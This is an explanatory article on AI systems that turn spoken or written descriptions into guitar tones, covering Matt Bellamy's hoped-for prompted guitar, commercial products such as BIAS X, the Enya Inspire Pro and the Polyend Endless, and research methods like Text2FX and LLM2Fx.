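Bellamy bought a majority share of the guitar maker Manson in 2019, so he would not have to persuade a manufacturer to take up his idea, as most guitarists would. Guitar World's *Muse Frontman Matt Bellamy Acquires Manson Guitar Works* quotes a statement in which he said he had "the best insight into the products". Ashton told guitarguitar that Bellamy takes part in everything from product ranges to licensing and strategy, while the staff run the company day to day.

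The workshop is used to strange requests. Ashton could name only one it had abandoned, a flying guitar, partly because of the "potentially lethal rotating blades". Bellamy remembers at least one partial failure too, a double-neck guitar on which one neck would be a controller for bending sustained notes. After about two years' work, he got what he described as a compromised version.

Bellamy could probably have a single AI guitar for himself fairly soon, since the 2019 instrument took a few weeks once the right companies were involved. A guitar for sale would probably take longer. In 2020 he was already talking about a collaboration with Graham Coxon and a replica of the Black Edition, which he thought might come out that year or the next. Coxon's guitar arrived in November 2026, and the company's website for the replica also dates from this year, though neither guitar needed any AI.

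Manson would also need help with the software. Fishman, Arturia and Mind supplied the technology for the synthesizer guitar, and another British company, ThorpyFX, builds Manson's fuzz pedal, as Curwen notes. Meng Ru Kuok, who has joined Manson as a partner, could help. He runs Caldecott Music Group, whose brands include the music-making platform BandLab. But Guitar World reported that Kuok joined in a personal capacity, and there is no sign that BandLab is working on a guitar with Bellamy.

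Caldecott also owns Guitar.com, the website that published Bellamy's remarks about AI. One businessman is connected to both Caldecott and Bellamy's company, but nothing suggests that this influenced the interview.

Bellamy has a financial interest in Manson, which sells guitars partly on their gadgets and partly on his name. Guitar World's *The most significant guitar in the career of the Muse guitarist* gives a price of £29,999 for the closest copy of the Black Edition. Manson is making nine, worth just under £270,000 if they all sell at that price. Simpler versions start at £11,999. Bellamy would gain if an AI guitar sold well, and even talking about one is good publicity for a company that wants to look modern. That is a reason to be a little sceptical of any claims he later makes for such a guitar. It is hardly evidence that his wish for one is insincere, since he was asking Manson for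 guitars full of electronics about two decades before he owned any of the company.

### The AI on the sound desk

Bellamy now gets his guitar sounds from Fractal units, which do the same job as the Kempers he used before. He wanted them to reproduce only his own amplifiers. According to Premier Guitar, Whitemyer spent 63 days capturing about 35 of these amplifiers, including a 1938 Gibson. The units can recall those sounds, but someone still has to choose which one suits a song.

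Muse may already use AI to help mix their live sound. Real Rock 105.7 reported that on the current tour an AI system operates parts of the sound desk, which an engineer uses to balance the voices and instruments. The system reportedly adjusts controls and volume levels on certain songs. The station didn't name the system or explain how it works, and its report appears to be the only published account.

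"Adjusting" could mean recalling stored settings or responding to the sound as it is played. Modern mixing desks can store the position of every control and recall it at a set point in a song. An engineer might find in rehearsal that a guitar solo is 4 decibels too quiet and store a cue that raises it by 4. If Bellamy plays harder the next night, so that the solo is only 1 decibel too quiet, the desk still adds 4 and the solo comes out 3 decibels too loud. Software that measured the solo as he played it would add only 1 decibel that night.

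Even that needn't involve AI. Engineers have long used compressors, which turn a sound down by a fixed rule whenever it gets too loud. The term "AI" fits better if the software has learned from examples to make a judgement that is hard to write as a rule, such as which instrument is carrying the melody and should stand out. The phrase "on certain songs" could describe any of these. It might mean stored cues, since engineers write those song by song, but an engineer could also switch on a listening system only for the songs that are hardest to mix.

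ETNow's *Muse FOH Engineer Marc Carolan Relies on Fourier Audio transform.engine*, published on 4 December 2026, describes part of the equipment used by Carolan, who mixes the sound that Muse's audience hears. The transform.engine runs plug-ins, which are small programs that process sound, and isolates them so that if one crashes the others keep working. Carolan has used it with Muse since 2023. He has built a compact copy of the band's stadium set-up inside it for club shows, and can switch between the two using the same show file.

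The article doesn't mention AI. The plug-ins Carolan names, such as a channel strip and imitations of tape machines, are conventional studio processing. The piece reads like publicity for the product, so it would probably have mentioned AI if the product were using it to mix Muse. The AI could be a plug-in that Carolan didn't name, or separate software that controls the desk. It could also be on a different desk, since large tours often have a second one for the sound the musicians hear. This evidence is too weak to identify the transform.engine as the AI system.

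If the system does judge levels by listening, Muse have already given a machine a more active part in their concerts than the talking guitar would need. The system would make decisions while the band played, whereas a guitarist could ask the guitar for a tone before the song, hear the result and reject it. The sound desk would therefore be a better example than the guitar, which doesn't exist yet, for anyone who thinks Bellamy contradicts himself by wanting both AI and authentic performance.

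## Products that choose settings from a description: the Enya Inspire Pro and BIAS X

In July 2026, four months before Bellamy spoke about prompting a guitar, the instrument maker Enya Music announced a guitar with "prompt-to-tone AI", a phrase from its press release, which Premier Guitar published as *Enya Music Introduces Flagship Inspire Pro Smart Guitar* (2026). The Inspire Pro's carbon-fibre body holds more than 50 amplifier models and effects, a processor to run them and a 20-watt loudspeaker, so its owner can play a heavily distorted riff with nothing plugged in. It may be the closest product on sale to what Bellamy described. It also works without outside equipment, which he hoped smaller technology would eventually allow.

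According to Enya Music's product page, *INSPIRE PRO SD*, the player describes a sound to a phone app, not to the guitar, by typing or speaking. The app offers three presets, which the player can preview before applying one. It can also work from live audio or a picture. One answer on the page mentions only text prompts, but Premier Guitar's video demonstration, *A Guitar With a 20-Watt Speaker Built In?*, also describes "a written or spoken prompt", so speech is probably available.

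After that, the player can reorder the effects and change individual parameters in the app. A touch bar on the guitar's body can vary a parameter during a song, much as Bellamy's touch pad does, and a wireless footswitch changes presets. The guitar has four presets for its own loudspeaker and four more for use with an amplifier or mixing desk. Bellamy estimated that he used as many as ten amplifier sounds in a show, so he or Whitemyer would have to load new presets partway through.

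Enya Music says that the guitar's processor "powers our AI tone generation", but doesn't make clear whether the AI itself runs inside the instrument. The AI probably runs on a remote server, and the processor runs the amplifier models and effects that the AI selects. Interpreting any sentence, recording or photograph usually takes a large AI model, and the chips in guitars are built for processing sound. If the AI is remote, the player would need an internet connection to get a new tone, but not to play through a saved one. The company also promises "zero latency", which no digital guitar can literally achieve, though the delay may be too short to notice.

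Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the Inspire Pro's AI. Guitar World's *Why virtuoso Ichika Nito is impressed by this amp modeler-meets-electric guitar* promises Eddie Van Halen's "brown sound" or Nile Rodgers' bright funk tone in seconds. But the article reads like an advertisement and repeats endorsements from Enya Music's own site, where five guitarists praise the instrument without mentioning the AI.

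### From a song title to a signal chain

Reviewers have tested the same idea more thoroughly in BIAS X, a Windows and Mac program from Positive Grid, which also makes the Reactor amplifier Korff reviewed. BIAS X has been on sale since at least September 2025. The guitarist plugs into the computer and plays through the program's imitations of amplifiers and effects. The player can type a description of up to 400 characters or upload up to 15 minutes of recorded music for the program to imitate, according to Nate's *Positive Grid BIAS X Review* for KVR Audio.

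MusicRadar's *The first fully generative, guitar tone design software tool* takes its title from Positive Grid's description of BIAS X. The company also says that it trained the program's AI on more than a million tones and that the AI "understands tone like a musician". The word "generative" is a little misleading. Josh, a reviewer for the music-software site Rekkerd, points out that the AI builds each tone from components already in the program and only changes their settings. So BIAS X is a text-to-tone system and can't invent an effect, unlike the Polyend Endless, a pedal whose effects an AI writes as program code.

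The choice is still very large. Sound On Sound's *Project* lists 33 amplifier models and 63 effects, and Josh counts 27 loudspeaker cabinets. There are about 212 million ways to combine one amplifier, one cabinet and three different effects in a row, not counting knob settings. Most of those combinations would not suit a particular song, and the AI has to find one that does.

Guitar World's *Among the easiest modeling plugins to get to grips with* describes a test by a reviewer who plays in a Toto tribute band and already knew how to sound like Toto's guitarist, Steve Lukather. This time the reviewer typed a request for a tone that would suit Toto's "Hold the Line". BIAS X chose a model of a Plexi, a Marshall amplifier from the 1960s. It put two pedals in front of the amplifier: a Dyna Comp, which is a compressor, and a Tube Screamer, a mild distortion pedal often used to push an amplifier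 harder. It also added a little reverb at the end of the signal chain.

The program chose all of this equipment from a request for the sound of one song. Lukather was using several amplifiers around that time, including a modified Fender and one or two Marshalls, so the Plexi was a sensible choice but not the only one. The program also set the parameters, and the reviewer found the gain, frequency balance and overall response "impressively close" on the first attempt.

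The order of the chain matters too. With the reverb last, the listener hears a distorted guitar in a room. If the reverb came first, the amplifier would distort the echoes as well, and the chords would blur.

Less obviously, the compressor changes how the amplifier responds to the player's hands. In the tanh model of distortion, picking a nearly clean A twice as hard makes the new harmonic at 330 hertz eight times as strong. If a compressor with a ratio of four to one comes first, it lets through only a quarter of the increase in decibels once it has reacted. The doubling becomes a rise of about 19 per cent, and the harmonic grows by a factor of about 1.7. Many players want that steadiness, but someone who accepted the chain without looking at it might wonder why picking harder no longer made the sound much rougher.

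Nate reports that BIAS X explains in writing why it chose each component, and he considers it a good teaching tool for that reason. The player can adjust every amplifier knob, pedal setting and microphone position by hand, or ask for a change in words, such as "less distortion".

Korff inferred from the Reactor's behaviour that its AI runs on Positive Grid's servers. In Korff's account, the servers analyse the prompt, select settings and components from those available, and send the values to the player's phone, which passes them to the amplifier. BIAS X probably works similarly, since Josh notes that its AI needs an internet connection and has no local version. Saved presets still work offline, and a slow connection would delay only the new tone.

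### What the reviewers had to correct

The same Guitar World reviewer then asked for a cleaner tone like the one in the verses of Toto's "Rosanna", and BIAS X chose different equipment with similar success. It did less well with the one-word prompt "djent", the name of a style of metal built on clipped, heavily distorted low notes. The first result was a high-gain metal tone that wasn't quite right, but asking for "tighter" and then "even tighter" fixed it. The reviewer didn't need to turn any knobs, but did need to hear what was wrong and know the word guitarists use for it.

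Nate found the results "hit and miss at times", but most were usable. Prompts that named a band and a song worked best. When asked for the lead guitar from Metallica's "Enter Sandman", the program captured much of what defines the original sound. Even its failures were never outlandish, because it can only use its own amplifiers and effects. Nate advises treating the AI's tone as a rough first version and adjusting it.

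The AI did worse with recordings than with words. Nate and Josh both got their best matches when the guitar was on its own or easy to hear. Korff had more trouble with the Reactor, which often missed when given a full song and was unreliable even with an isolated guitar. A finished recording is hard to match because the bass, cymbals and voices share many of the guitar's frequencies, and the guitar's sound also reflects the player's hands and the studio's processing. A song title avoids this problem if the AI already has information about how the guitarist got the sound.

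Image prompts can work when they show equipment. The Reactor recognised a photograph of a Roland Jazz Chorus, an amplifier known for its clean sound, and produced some usable tones from it. Korff also uploaded two selfies, and the AI labelled one "Midwest emo" and made a "melancholic, lo-fi bedroom pop" preset from the other. Enya Music also advertises image prompts, which guitarists will probably find more fun than useful.

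One reader commenting under Nate's review in September 2025 enjoyed the AI but complained that BIAS X used too much of the computer's processor and added latency it didn't report. Recording software normally corrects for a program's delay, but only if the program reports it. Josh later found that BIAS X put a light load on the processor, though on a powerful laptop with 48 gigabytes of memory.

All these reviews are favourable, but each relies on one person's judgement, and none included a blind comparison of the AI's settings with a human's. They are good evidence that text-to-tone can produce a usable sound and that a correction or two often improves it, but weaker evidence that it saves an expert much time. Before trying the AI, the Guitar World reviewer had built a good clean tone in BIAS X by hand in a few minutes.

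### What Bellamy's guitar would add

If Enya Music's description is accurate, guitarists can already buy a guitar, the Inspire Pro, and tell it how to sound, and its built-in electronics will produce that sound. It costs $899, or $649 with different pickups and hardware. Positive Grid sells a similar product, the Reactor amplifier, which accepts spoken prompts, according to Sound On Sound's *Positive Grid launch Reactor amp range*. The company's older *Spark* app also responds to speech, but the examples given are requests for songs and backing tracks. *Mooer debuts Future Flex, a next-gen amp modeler with a built-in speaker* (Weller, 2026) reports that the Future Flex, announced the day before RadarOnline's article, also has AI, but that alone doesn't show that a player can ask it for a tone.

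Bellamy talked about speaking to the guitar, whereas Inspire Pro players speak to a phone. The difference is trivial at home, but on stage the player would have to stop playing, find the phone, listen to three presets and pick one. A microphone in the guitar would remove some of that work, but the system would have to distinguish commands from the lyrics and the noise of a rock band.

Speed is another problem. Bellamy's comparison was with synthesizers that produce a tone in seconds, but Korff waited about a minute for the Reactor to respond to each prompt. If a correction takes as long as the first request, a tone that needs one correction takes about two minutes, plus listening time. That is fine in a studio but far too long between songs in an arena. Enya Music claims that its presets arrive instantly, but nobody seems to have timed them independently.

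For now, the practical way to use such a system in a concert is to make the tones beforehand and recall them by foot. Josh complains that a BIAS X preset can't store separate versions of its settings for, say, the verse and the chorus, so the player would need a preset for each. This would affect Bellamy, who changes sounds several times within a song. It helps a little that version 1.2, according to Rekkerd, lets players assign the program's parameters to a footswitch or an external MIDI controller. Bellamy's touch pad sends MIDI, so in principle he could ask for a fuzz tone in words before the show and control its gain with a finger during the solo.

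Building everything into one instrument could also make the AI more accurate. BIAS X has to work with whatever guitar the player owns, and the same settings will sound thinner from a Telecaster than from many Gibsons. Enya Music knows which pickups are in each Inspire Pro and could adjust its presets to suit them. A Manson guitar could have the same advantage. Guitar World's *Describe the tone you’re after. BIAS X brings it to life* reports that BIAS X is meant to adapt to its owner's playing and tastes over time. This appears to be the maker's claim, and none of the reviewers tested it.

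For Bellamy, the biggest shortcoming is probably the choice of amplifiers. His current equipment reproduces only his own, about 35 of them. BIAS X has 33 amplifier models, but Positive Grid chose them, and Josh notes that the program cannot capture an owner's amplifier. It could analyze a recording of Bellamy's 1938 Gibson and suggest the closest of its models, which is often good enough for a guitarist who wants to sound like Lukather. Bellamy would want an AI that could recognize the sound of each of his own amplifiers and tell which one he meant.

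## How a computer turns words into effect settings

Korff had to infer from the Reactor's behaviour how it chooses a tone, but researchers have published two methods in enough detail to follow step by step. One repeatedly compares the sound with the description and adjusts the effects until the two match. The other uses a large language model, an AI system trained on text, to write the settings.

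### Moving a sound towards a description

A computer can't directly compare a guitar chord with the word "warm". *Text2FX* (Chu, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2024) solves this by using CLAP, an existing AI model, to turn both into lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings. CLAP was trained on millions of recordings paired with text. Training moves each recording's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions, so matching sounds and descriptions end up close together.

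The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, drawn as arrows. It is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. A cosine of 1 means that the arrows point the same way. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses two. If "warm" is (3, 4) and a clean guitar is (5, 0), the cosine is 15 ÷ 25, or 0.6. An equalizer setting that moves the guitar to (4, 3) raises the cosine to 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96.

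Text2FX looks for the settings that make this quantity as small as possible:

1 − cos( A(F(x, θ)), T(d) )

Here x is the clean recording, d is the description and θ is the full list of effect parameters. F is the effects chain, which processes x using those parameters. A and T are the two halves of CLAP, which turn audio and text, respectively, into embeddings.

The program starts from random settings and processes the recording. It then calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the result, adjusts them all slightly in the direction that improves it, and repeats this 600 times. Since a bad starting point can spoil the result, the program makes three attempts and keeps the one with the best score. The method needs effects that respond smoothly and have formulas the program can access. Chu and colleagues used a reverb with 23 parameters and an equalizer, which turns chosen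 bands of frequencies up or down. The equalizer has 18 parameters, because each of its six bands has a frequency, a width and an amount of boost or cut.

This can go wrong if the guitar is already warm, because the program may change something irrelevant, such as the volume, to gain a slightly better score. Chu and colleagues therefore tried a variant that compares directions of change:

1 − cos( A(F(x, θ)) − A(x), T(d) − T(c) )

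The new symbol, c, stands for a contrasting description such as "not warm". The program now tries to move the sound in the direction from "not warm" to "warm", whatever the starting sound.

To test both versions, the researchers wrote 60 descriptions, from "bright" to "coming from a speaker under a blanket", and applied them to recordings of speech and music. Listeners compared each original with both Text2FX versions, a copy with random effect settings and an unchanged copy. They rated how far each had moved in the described direction, on a scale from −2 to 2. After the researchers removed unreliable answers, 924 evaluations from 167 people remained.

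With the equalizer alone, the plain version received a positive rating 48 per cent of the time and the directional version 45 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for random settings. With reverb alone, the figures were 52 and 53 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for random settings. The method helped a good deal with the equalizer but hardly at all with reverb, perhaps because almost any reverb makes a sound more "spacious" or "echoey".

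Chu and colleagues emphasise that at least one of the two versions succeeded in 67 to 74 per cent of evaluations. For reverb, though, two independent random attempts should do just as well. If each fails 51 per cent of the time, both fail about 26 per cent of the time, so at least one succeeds about 74 per cent of the time. For the equalizer, the same calculation gives only 40 per cent, well below Text2FX's 67 per cent, so offering a guitarist two versions to choose from would help there.

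The embeddings may be part of the problem. *Do Joint Language-Audio Embeddings Encode Perceptual Timbre Semantics?* (Deng, Pardo and Pappas, 2025) compared four embedding models with ratings by 34 musically trained listeners of 61 instruments on 16 words such as "bright" and "raspy". On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best model's average correlation with the listeners was 0.117, and that of the version of CLAP behind Text2FX was 0.027. The models did better when the researchers applied an effect to one recording and gradually strengthened it. Three of the four then moved the sound closer to the right word in about 70 to 80 per cent of cases. These embeddings seem better at tracking a change to one sound than at judging how warm or bright different instruments are.

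### Asking a language model for the numbers

*Can Large Language Models Predict Audio Effects Parameters from Natural Language?* (Doh, Koo and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM2Fx, a system that works without the search. It tells a language model that it is an expert audio engineer, asks it in a single sentence to turn a description into parameters, and requires an answer in JSON, a text format that other programs can read.

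In one example, the request was for a reverb for a "church" guitar sound. The model returned 25 numbers. Twelve of these were decay values, which control how long each frequency band rings on. They fell steadily from 3.0 for the lowest band to 0.1 for the highest. This is sensible because high frequencies die away sooner than low ones in a real church.

In its basic form, LLM2Fx relies on what its language model has learned about audio from text and doesn't analyse the guitar's sound. Doh and colleagues also tried giving the model measurements of the recording, the effect's program code, and five example descriptions with the settings people had chosen for them.

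They compared the results with settings that members of the public had chosen for the same words in earlier online studies. After discarding words with too little data or no clear link to the sound, they had seven words for the equalizer and 19 for reverb. For each word they generated 50 sets of parameters and applied them to recordings of guitar, drums and piano. They scored the results by maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which measures how different two collections are:

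MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are recordings processed with the system's settings, y and y′ are recordings processed with people's settings, and k measures how similar two recordings are. If the two collections are alike, the terms cancel and the score is zero. These are the scores for guitar:

| Source of the settings | Equalizer | Reverb |
|---|---|---|
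| Random | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Text2FX | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o, description only | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B, description only | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B with examples, code and measurements | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| People, compared with one another | 0.07 | 0.05 |

GPT-4o came fairly close to people's equalizer settings but did little better than chance with reverb. Mistral 7B, a small model, improved greatly on reverb when given all the extra material, but the program code alone made its reverb settings worse than random, at 0.75. Reverb designs vary a lot, so a model may not be able to infer what a particular control does from general knowledge of reverb. Examples help, and Bellamy could supply them by adding a short description to each of his saved presets. The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

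Doh and colleagues ran no listening test, and scores on their measure, MMD, can differ from listeners' judgments. Averaged over the three instruments, Text2FX's equalizer settings scored slightly worse than random ones on MMD, but Chu's listeners had rated them positively about twice as often as random ones.

Ki, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict in *FxSearcher*, where 16 people rated how well processed sounds matched their text descriptions on a scale from 1 to 5. On instrumental recordings, Text2FX averaged 3.19 and LLM2Fx 2.70. Their own system, FxSearcher, averaged 3.46, but it could also use distortion, delay and two other effects. Text2FX scored best on CLAP's measure of closeness, so beyond a certain point a closer match in the embeddings did not mean a better match to listeners.

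Neither original method chooses which effects to use, though a real request often requires it. In *LLM2Fx-Tools*, Doh, Koo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pick from nine effects and put them in order. Its main task was to reproduce the processing on a reference recording, with a clean version available for comparison. Sixteen listeners rated the similarity out of 100, and the new system scored 62.8, compared with 39.1 for the unprocessed sound. A simpler program that always applied every effect scored 16.2, so a badly chosen chain can be worse for a guitarist than no effects.

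### "Warmer, with a long echo"

Suppose a guitarist is playing a song at 120 beats a minute and asks for a sound that is "warmer, with a long echo". A language model might return these settings, which are invented for illustration:

| Parameter | Invented value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equalizer at 200 hertz | +3 decibels | Low harmonics become 1.41 times as high |
| Equalizer at 3,000 hertz | −4 decibels | High harmonics shrink to 0.63 of their height |
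| Delay time | 500 milliseconds | One echo on every beat |
| Feedback | 0.5 | Each echo is half the height of the last |

Feedback is the share of each echo that the delay sends back into itself to make the next one. At 0.5, the echo falls to about a thousandth of its original height after ten repeats, which take five seconds. It is then 60 decibels quieter and practically silent.

But "long" could also mean the gap between echoes. With a delay time of one second and a feedback of 0.25, five repeats bring the echo down by the same amount, again in five seconds. This setting leaves gaps, while the other fills the space between chords. The player has to hear both to know which one they meant.

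"Warmer" causes a different problem because it is a comparison. If the guitarist already has a 3-decibel boost at 200 hertz, a system that receives only the words might set the same value again without adding any warmth, so it also needs the current settings. It also has to leave the echo unchanged if the guitarist next asks only for less treble.

*InstructFX2FX* (Yu, Liessens Dujardin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods to handle such follow-up requests. A language model chooses the effects and starting values, and a search guided by CLAP then adjusts them. The researchers tested ten pairs of equalizer instructions, such as "warm" followed by "heavy", on violin and piano. In nine of the ten pairs, the result was closer to a combination of people's settings for both words than when they asked the language model again. The system also saves intermediate versions, so the user can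 move a slider to choose how much of the change to keep, which is useful for a word like "warmer" that doesn't specify an amount.

Two recent studies of mixing suggest that an AI cannot easily correct its own settings by listening to the result. *Agentic Music Post-Production* (2026) reports that telling a model that can process audio to listen and revise does not consistently improve a mix, although a component trained specifically to correct parameters does help. *TOMORI* (2026) describes an AI system that operates the recording program REAPER. The system carried out explicit requests precisely, but its edits were less similar to human edits when the requests were abstract. Prompting it to measure the audio brought no clear overall improvement on a selection of the abstract requests. A guitarist who can say "cut 3,000 hertz by 4 decibels" will therefore probably get a more reliable result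 than one who says "warmer", but guitarists who know enough to be that specific also have the least need for the system.

### Why "warm" has no single setting

People don't agree on what such words mean. In *One Prompt, Many Sounds*, Stylianou, Francombe and colleagues (2026) gave 11 people 120 requests, each with a sound clip. They moved a point around a square until the sound fitted the request. One direction changed the balance between bass and treble, and the other changed the balance between the middle frequencies and both ends, by up to 6 decibels either way.

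The researchers measured disagreement with a single figure that combines the spread in both directions. It ranged from 2.19 for the request people agreed on most to 250.60 for the one they agreed on least. If the spread was equal and unrelated in the two directions, those figures correspond to typical differences from the average of about 1.2 and 4 decibels. Four decibels is a large difference on a control that stops at 6, and at that level of disagreement one person may be adding bass while another removes it.

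Because an average of such answers might please nobody, Stylianou and colleagues trained a language model to reproduce the range of people's choices. A guitar could similarly offer several versions of "warm", much as Enya Music's app offers three presets. It could also learn which version its owner usually picks. This would partly address the worry that text-to-tone will give everyone the same sound, since the guitar would be less likely to offer the most common version.

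*TimberAgent* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the phrase "warm guitar tone". Its program searches a library of guitar presets for the best match to a description, a sample of sound or both. When the researchers replaced accurate descriptions with that one phrase, the average error of searching by words rose from about 1.5 to 12.7, on a scale that combines errors in all the parameters. Searching by sound had an error of 0.3, though some of the test recordings were also in the library. In a stricter test with 1,063 presets and no shared recordings, searching by sound still had a lower error than searching by words, 8.0 against 24.2.

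A short recording can evidently convey more about a sound than an adjective can, and searching by recording would suit Bellamy well. He already has a library of roughly 35 captured amplifiers, and a program that searched only that library would always return one of his own sounds. He could play it a few seconds of an old Muse recording and ask for the nearest match. The search itself took about five thousandths of a second, using embeddings prepared in advance and not counting the time taken by any language model.

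He and colleagues also asked 26 people to compare their system's settings with settings made by hand for four guitar solos. The system's settings averaged 71.6 out of 100, and the handmade ones averaged 51.7. The study's records don't show who made the settings by hand or how long they spent, so the result doesn't show that the system can beat a skilled guitarist or technician.

### Why distortion is harder to set than an equalizer

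An equalizer setting, such as a boost of 3 decibels at 200 hertz, has the same effect whether the guitarist plays softly or hard, on one string or six. But the effect of distortion depends on how hard the player picks, and when two notes sound together, distortion also creates frequencies that neither string produced.

Two notes with frequencies f and g create new tones at 2f − g and 2g − f, among others. An A at 110 hertz and the E above it, at about 165, add tones close to 55 and 220 hertz. Both are also A's, so the chord sounds bigger. If the player swaps the E for a C sharp, at about 139 hertz, the new tones fall near 81 and 167 hertz. These are E's, but the first is about a fifth of a semitone flat and the second about a quarter sharp, which makes the chord sound rough. A gain setting that suits one chord can therefore spoil another, and the system can't predict from a description of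 the tone which chords the player will use.

The order of the signal chain adds to the difficulty. *EG-VAE* (2026), a paper on transferring guitar tones, represents the finished sound as amp(effects(x)), where x is the clean signal. If a system responds to a request for warmth by adding 3 decibels of bass with an equalizer before the amplifier, the amplifier also distorts the bass more, which can make the sound muddier. The system therefore has to set the effects and the amplifier together.

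In *CTAG-FX*, Jo and Choi (2026) show how hard it is to judge distortion by the usual measurements. They asked GPT-4o for settings for four guitar tones: a soft clean sound, an amplifier "crunch", a fuzz and the distortion of the RAT pedal. Each answer had 78 parameters. The three distorted tones had broadly similar frequency balances. The researchers then shuffled the numbers, so that a value meant for one control went to another. This changed the average frequency balance of the clean tone by 6.4 decibels but that of the fuzz by only 0.8.

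The shuffled settings did not necessarily sound right. Heavy distortion may fill in the harmonics so thoroughly that the average frequency balance hardly shows what the controls are doing. Measuring the harmonics themselves separated the tones better. A system that checked only frequency balance could accept a poor fuzz tone.

Distortion also causes problems for the search that Text2FX uses, because the formulas of many commercial effects are hidden. FxSearcher avoids this problem by trying up to 100 settings, using the scores so far to choose which to try next. Yu and colleagues used the same kind of search for distortion and delay, and found that the sound often changed erratically instead of steadily approaching the description.

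FxSearcher also steers away from "A harsh, distorted, muddy, unclear, oversaturated, unpleasant sound". Listeners rated the results 3.47 out of 5 on average with this rule and 2.99 without it. The recordings included speech, for which the rule makes sense, but it would be awkward on a guitar. Bellamy's fuzz tones are harsh, distorted and oversaturated on purpose, so a system for guitarists would need a different definition of a bad sound.

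### Giving the command aloud

A voice-controlled guitar has to turn speech into text before it can choose effect settings. If its speech recognition got each word right 95 per cent of the time, and mistakes were independent, it would get all five words of "warmer, with a long echo" right only 77 per cent of the time. A language model can repair some errors, such as "long gecko" for "long echo", but it can't easily repair one that still makes sense, such as "gain at fifteen" for "gain at fifty".

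A loud stage makes such errors more likely. As a rough guide, a raised voice measures 75 decibels at one metre and gains 6 decibels each time the distance halves, so it would reach a microphone in the guitar's body, half a metre from the mouth, at about 81 decibels. If the band is playing at 100 decibels there, its sound has around 80 times the power of the voice. A microphone three centimetres from the lips would pick up the voice at about 105 decibels, louder than the band.

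Bellamy's vocal microphone would therefore be a better choice than a microphone on the guitar, even though it also picks up his guitar cabinet and the cymbals. A footswitch could send the vocal microphone's signal to the speech recognition instead of the arena's speakers while he held it down, so the audience wouldn't hear the command. The system would also ignore his lyrics, because it would listen only while the switch was down.

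Software can sometimes tell singing from speech without a switch. *Transhuman Ansambl* (2024) describes a performance in which an artist's live voice triggers responses from 16 other voices. The developers sampled the artist's voice in various situations and set frequency limits so that the system would react to singing but not to talking. A voice-controlled guitar would need to react to speech and ignore singing. Limits tuned to one voice might well fail with another singer, or when the microphone also picks up cymbals.

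Even a correctly heard command can produce an unwelcome sound, and in an arena thousands of people would hear it. With a feedback of 0.5, echoes fade. At 1.05, each echo's amplitude is 5 per cent greater than the last, so with a half-second delay the amplitude doubles about every seven seconds until something overloads. Software can block such values, and the system that He and colleagues built checks every setting against permitted limits before applying it. But limits won't block a normal setting used at the wrong moment. Guitarists often want a large boost for a solo, but the same boost would be too loud in a quiet verse.

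This is why a player might want to confirm a change before anyone else hears it. The system could show the planned change and wait for a foot tap. If Bellamy wore earphones on stage, it could play him a short preview. In rehearsal he could turn the confirmation off, since a wrong guess there does no harm and might be interesting. During a show, Whitemyer could check the new tone on headphones at the side of the stage and switch it in when it was right.

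## A pedal whose effects are written by AI: the Polyend Endless

In January 2026 the Polish instrument maker Polyend announced a $299 effects pedal called the Endless. MusicRadar's *If you can describe the effect, you can make your own* (2026) describes it as an aluminium box with three knobs, two footswitches and a small processor that runs whichever effect program the owner has loaded. Owners can download finished effects from a free library or write their own in the programming language C++. They can also describe an effect in ordinary words on a website called Playground, where an AI writes the program.

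BIAS X and the Inspire Pro choose from amplifiers and effects that their makers have already built. Playground can create an effect that nobody has built before, but it is much slower and its results are harder to predict.

### From a description to a program

The owner registers the pedal, opens Playground in a web browser and types a description of the effect. Playground usually returns three ideas, each with suggested functions for the knobs and the left footswitch. The owner picks one or asks for changes. This stage is free, as O'Brien notes in *This AI guitar pedal let me roll my own effects*, a review for the technology site The Verge.

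Several AI agents, which are programs built on language models, then divide up the work. They interpret the request, select suitable sound-processing code, write the program and test it, according to Polyend's product page, *Endless*. Polyend's founder, Piotr Raczyński, explained in MusicRadar's *We hate AI slop* that the system first searches the code Polyend has written over the years for its own instruments. If someone wants an overdrive followed by a reverb and a delay, it tries to find all three and join them. It writes the sound processing from scratch only when the library has nothing suitable, so people may have written much of an "AI-made" effect.

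Most of the AI behind the Endless is probably other companies' general-purpose models, working with Polyend's code. Raczyński told MusicRadar that Polyend pays to use outside models, and the product page mentions the freedom to change AI providers. O'Brien, however, writes that Polyend trained its own language model.

When the program is ready, the owner downloads it as a file and connects the pedal to a computer, tablet or phone by USB. The pedal appears as a drive, and the owner drags the file onto it. After playing, the owner can go back to Playground to ask for changes, each of which produces a new file.

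*Getting setup to develop for the Polyend Endless*, a guide on the company's forum for people who write their own effects, explains what an effect's program contains. The main routine runs continuously and processes the incoming audio samples. For a fuzz, it could multiply each sample by the gain and apply the tanh curve. For a half-second delay, it could add a quieter copy of the sample that arrived 24,000 samples earlier to the current one. The pedal has enough memory for about 50 seconds of mono sound. Another routine updates the program's values when the player turns a knob.

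Bounce, one of 20 launch effects listed in Guitar Pedal X's *Polyend releases intriguing Endless AI Prompted Multi-FX with Swappable Magnetic Face Plates* (2026), spaces its echoes like the impacts of a bouncing ball. If the ball keeps 80 per cent of its speed at each bounce, each gap is 80 per cent as long as the one before. A first gap of 500 milliseconds leads to gaps of 400, 320 and 256, and the bouncing dies out after 2.5 seconds. An ordinary delay can't do this at any setting, because it keeps every gap the same length. Polyend's programmers may well have written Bounce themselves, but a guitarist could ask Playground for something similar, whereas a text-to-tone system with only ordinary delays to choose from would have to reject the request or offer a poor substitute.

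The guitarist gives up some control in return. BIAS X lets its owner adjust every component of a tone by hand, but an Endless effect has only the controls its program provides. If a fuzz is too bright and none of its knobs controls brightness, the owner has to ask for another version or fix the problem elsewhere in the signal chain. O'Brien regretted that Polyend doesn't let users see and edit the code Playground writes.

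### Why the AI adds no latency

Playground takes minutes to write an effect, but this adds no latency because the AI finishes before the guitarist starts playing. Playground runs on Polyend's servers and those of outside companies. The pedal runs only the finished program and needs no internet connection.

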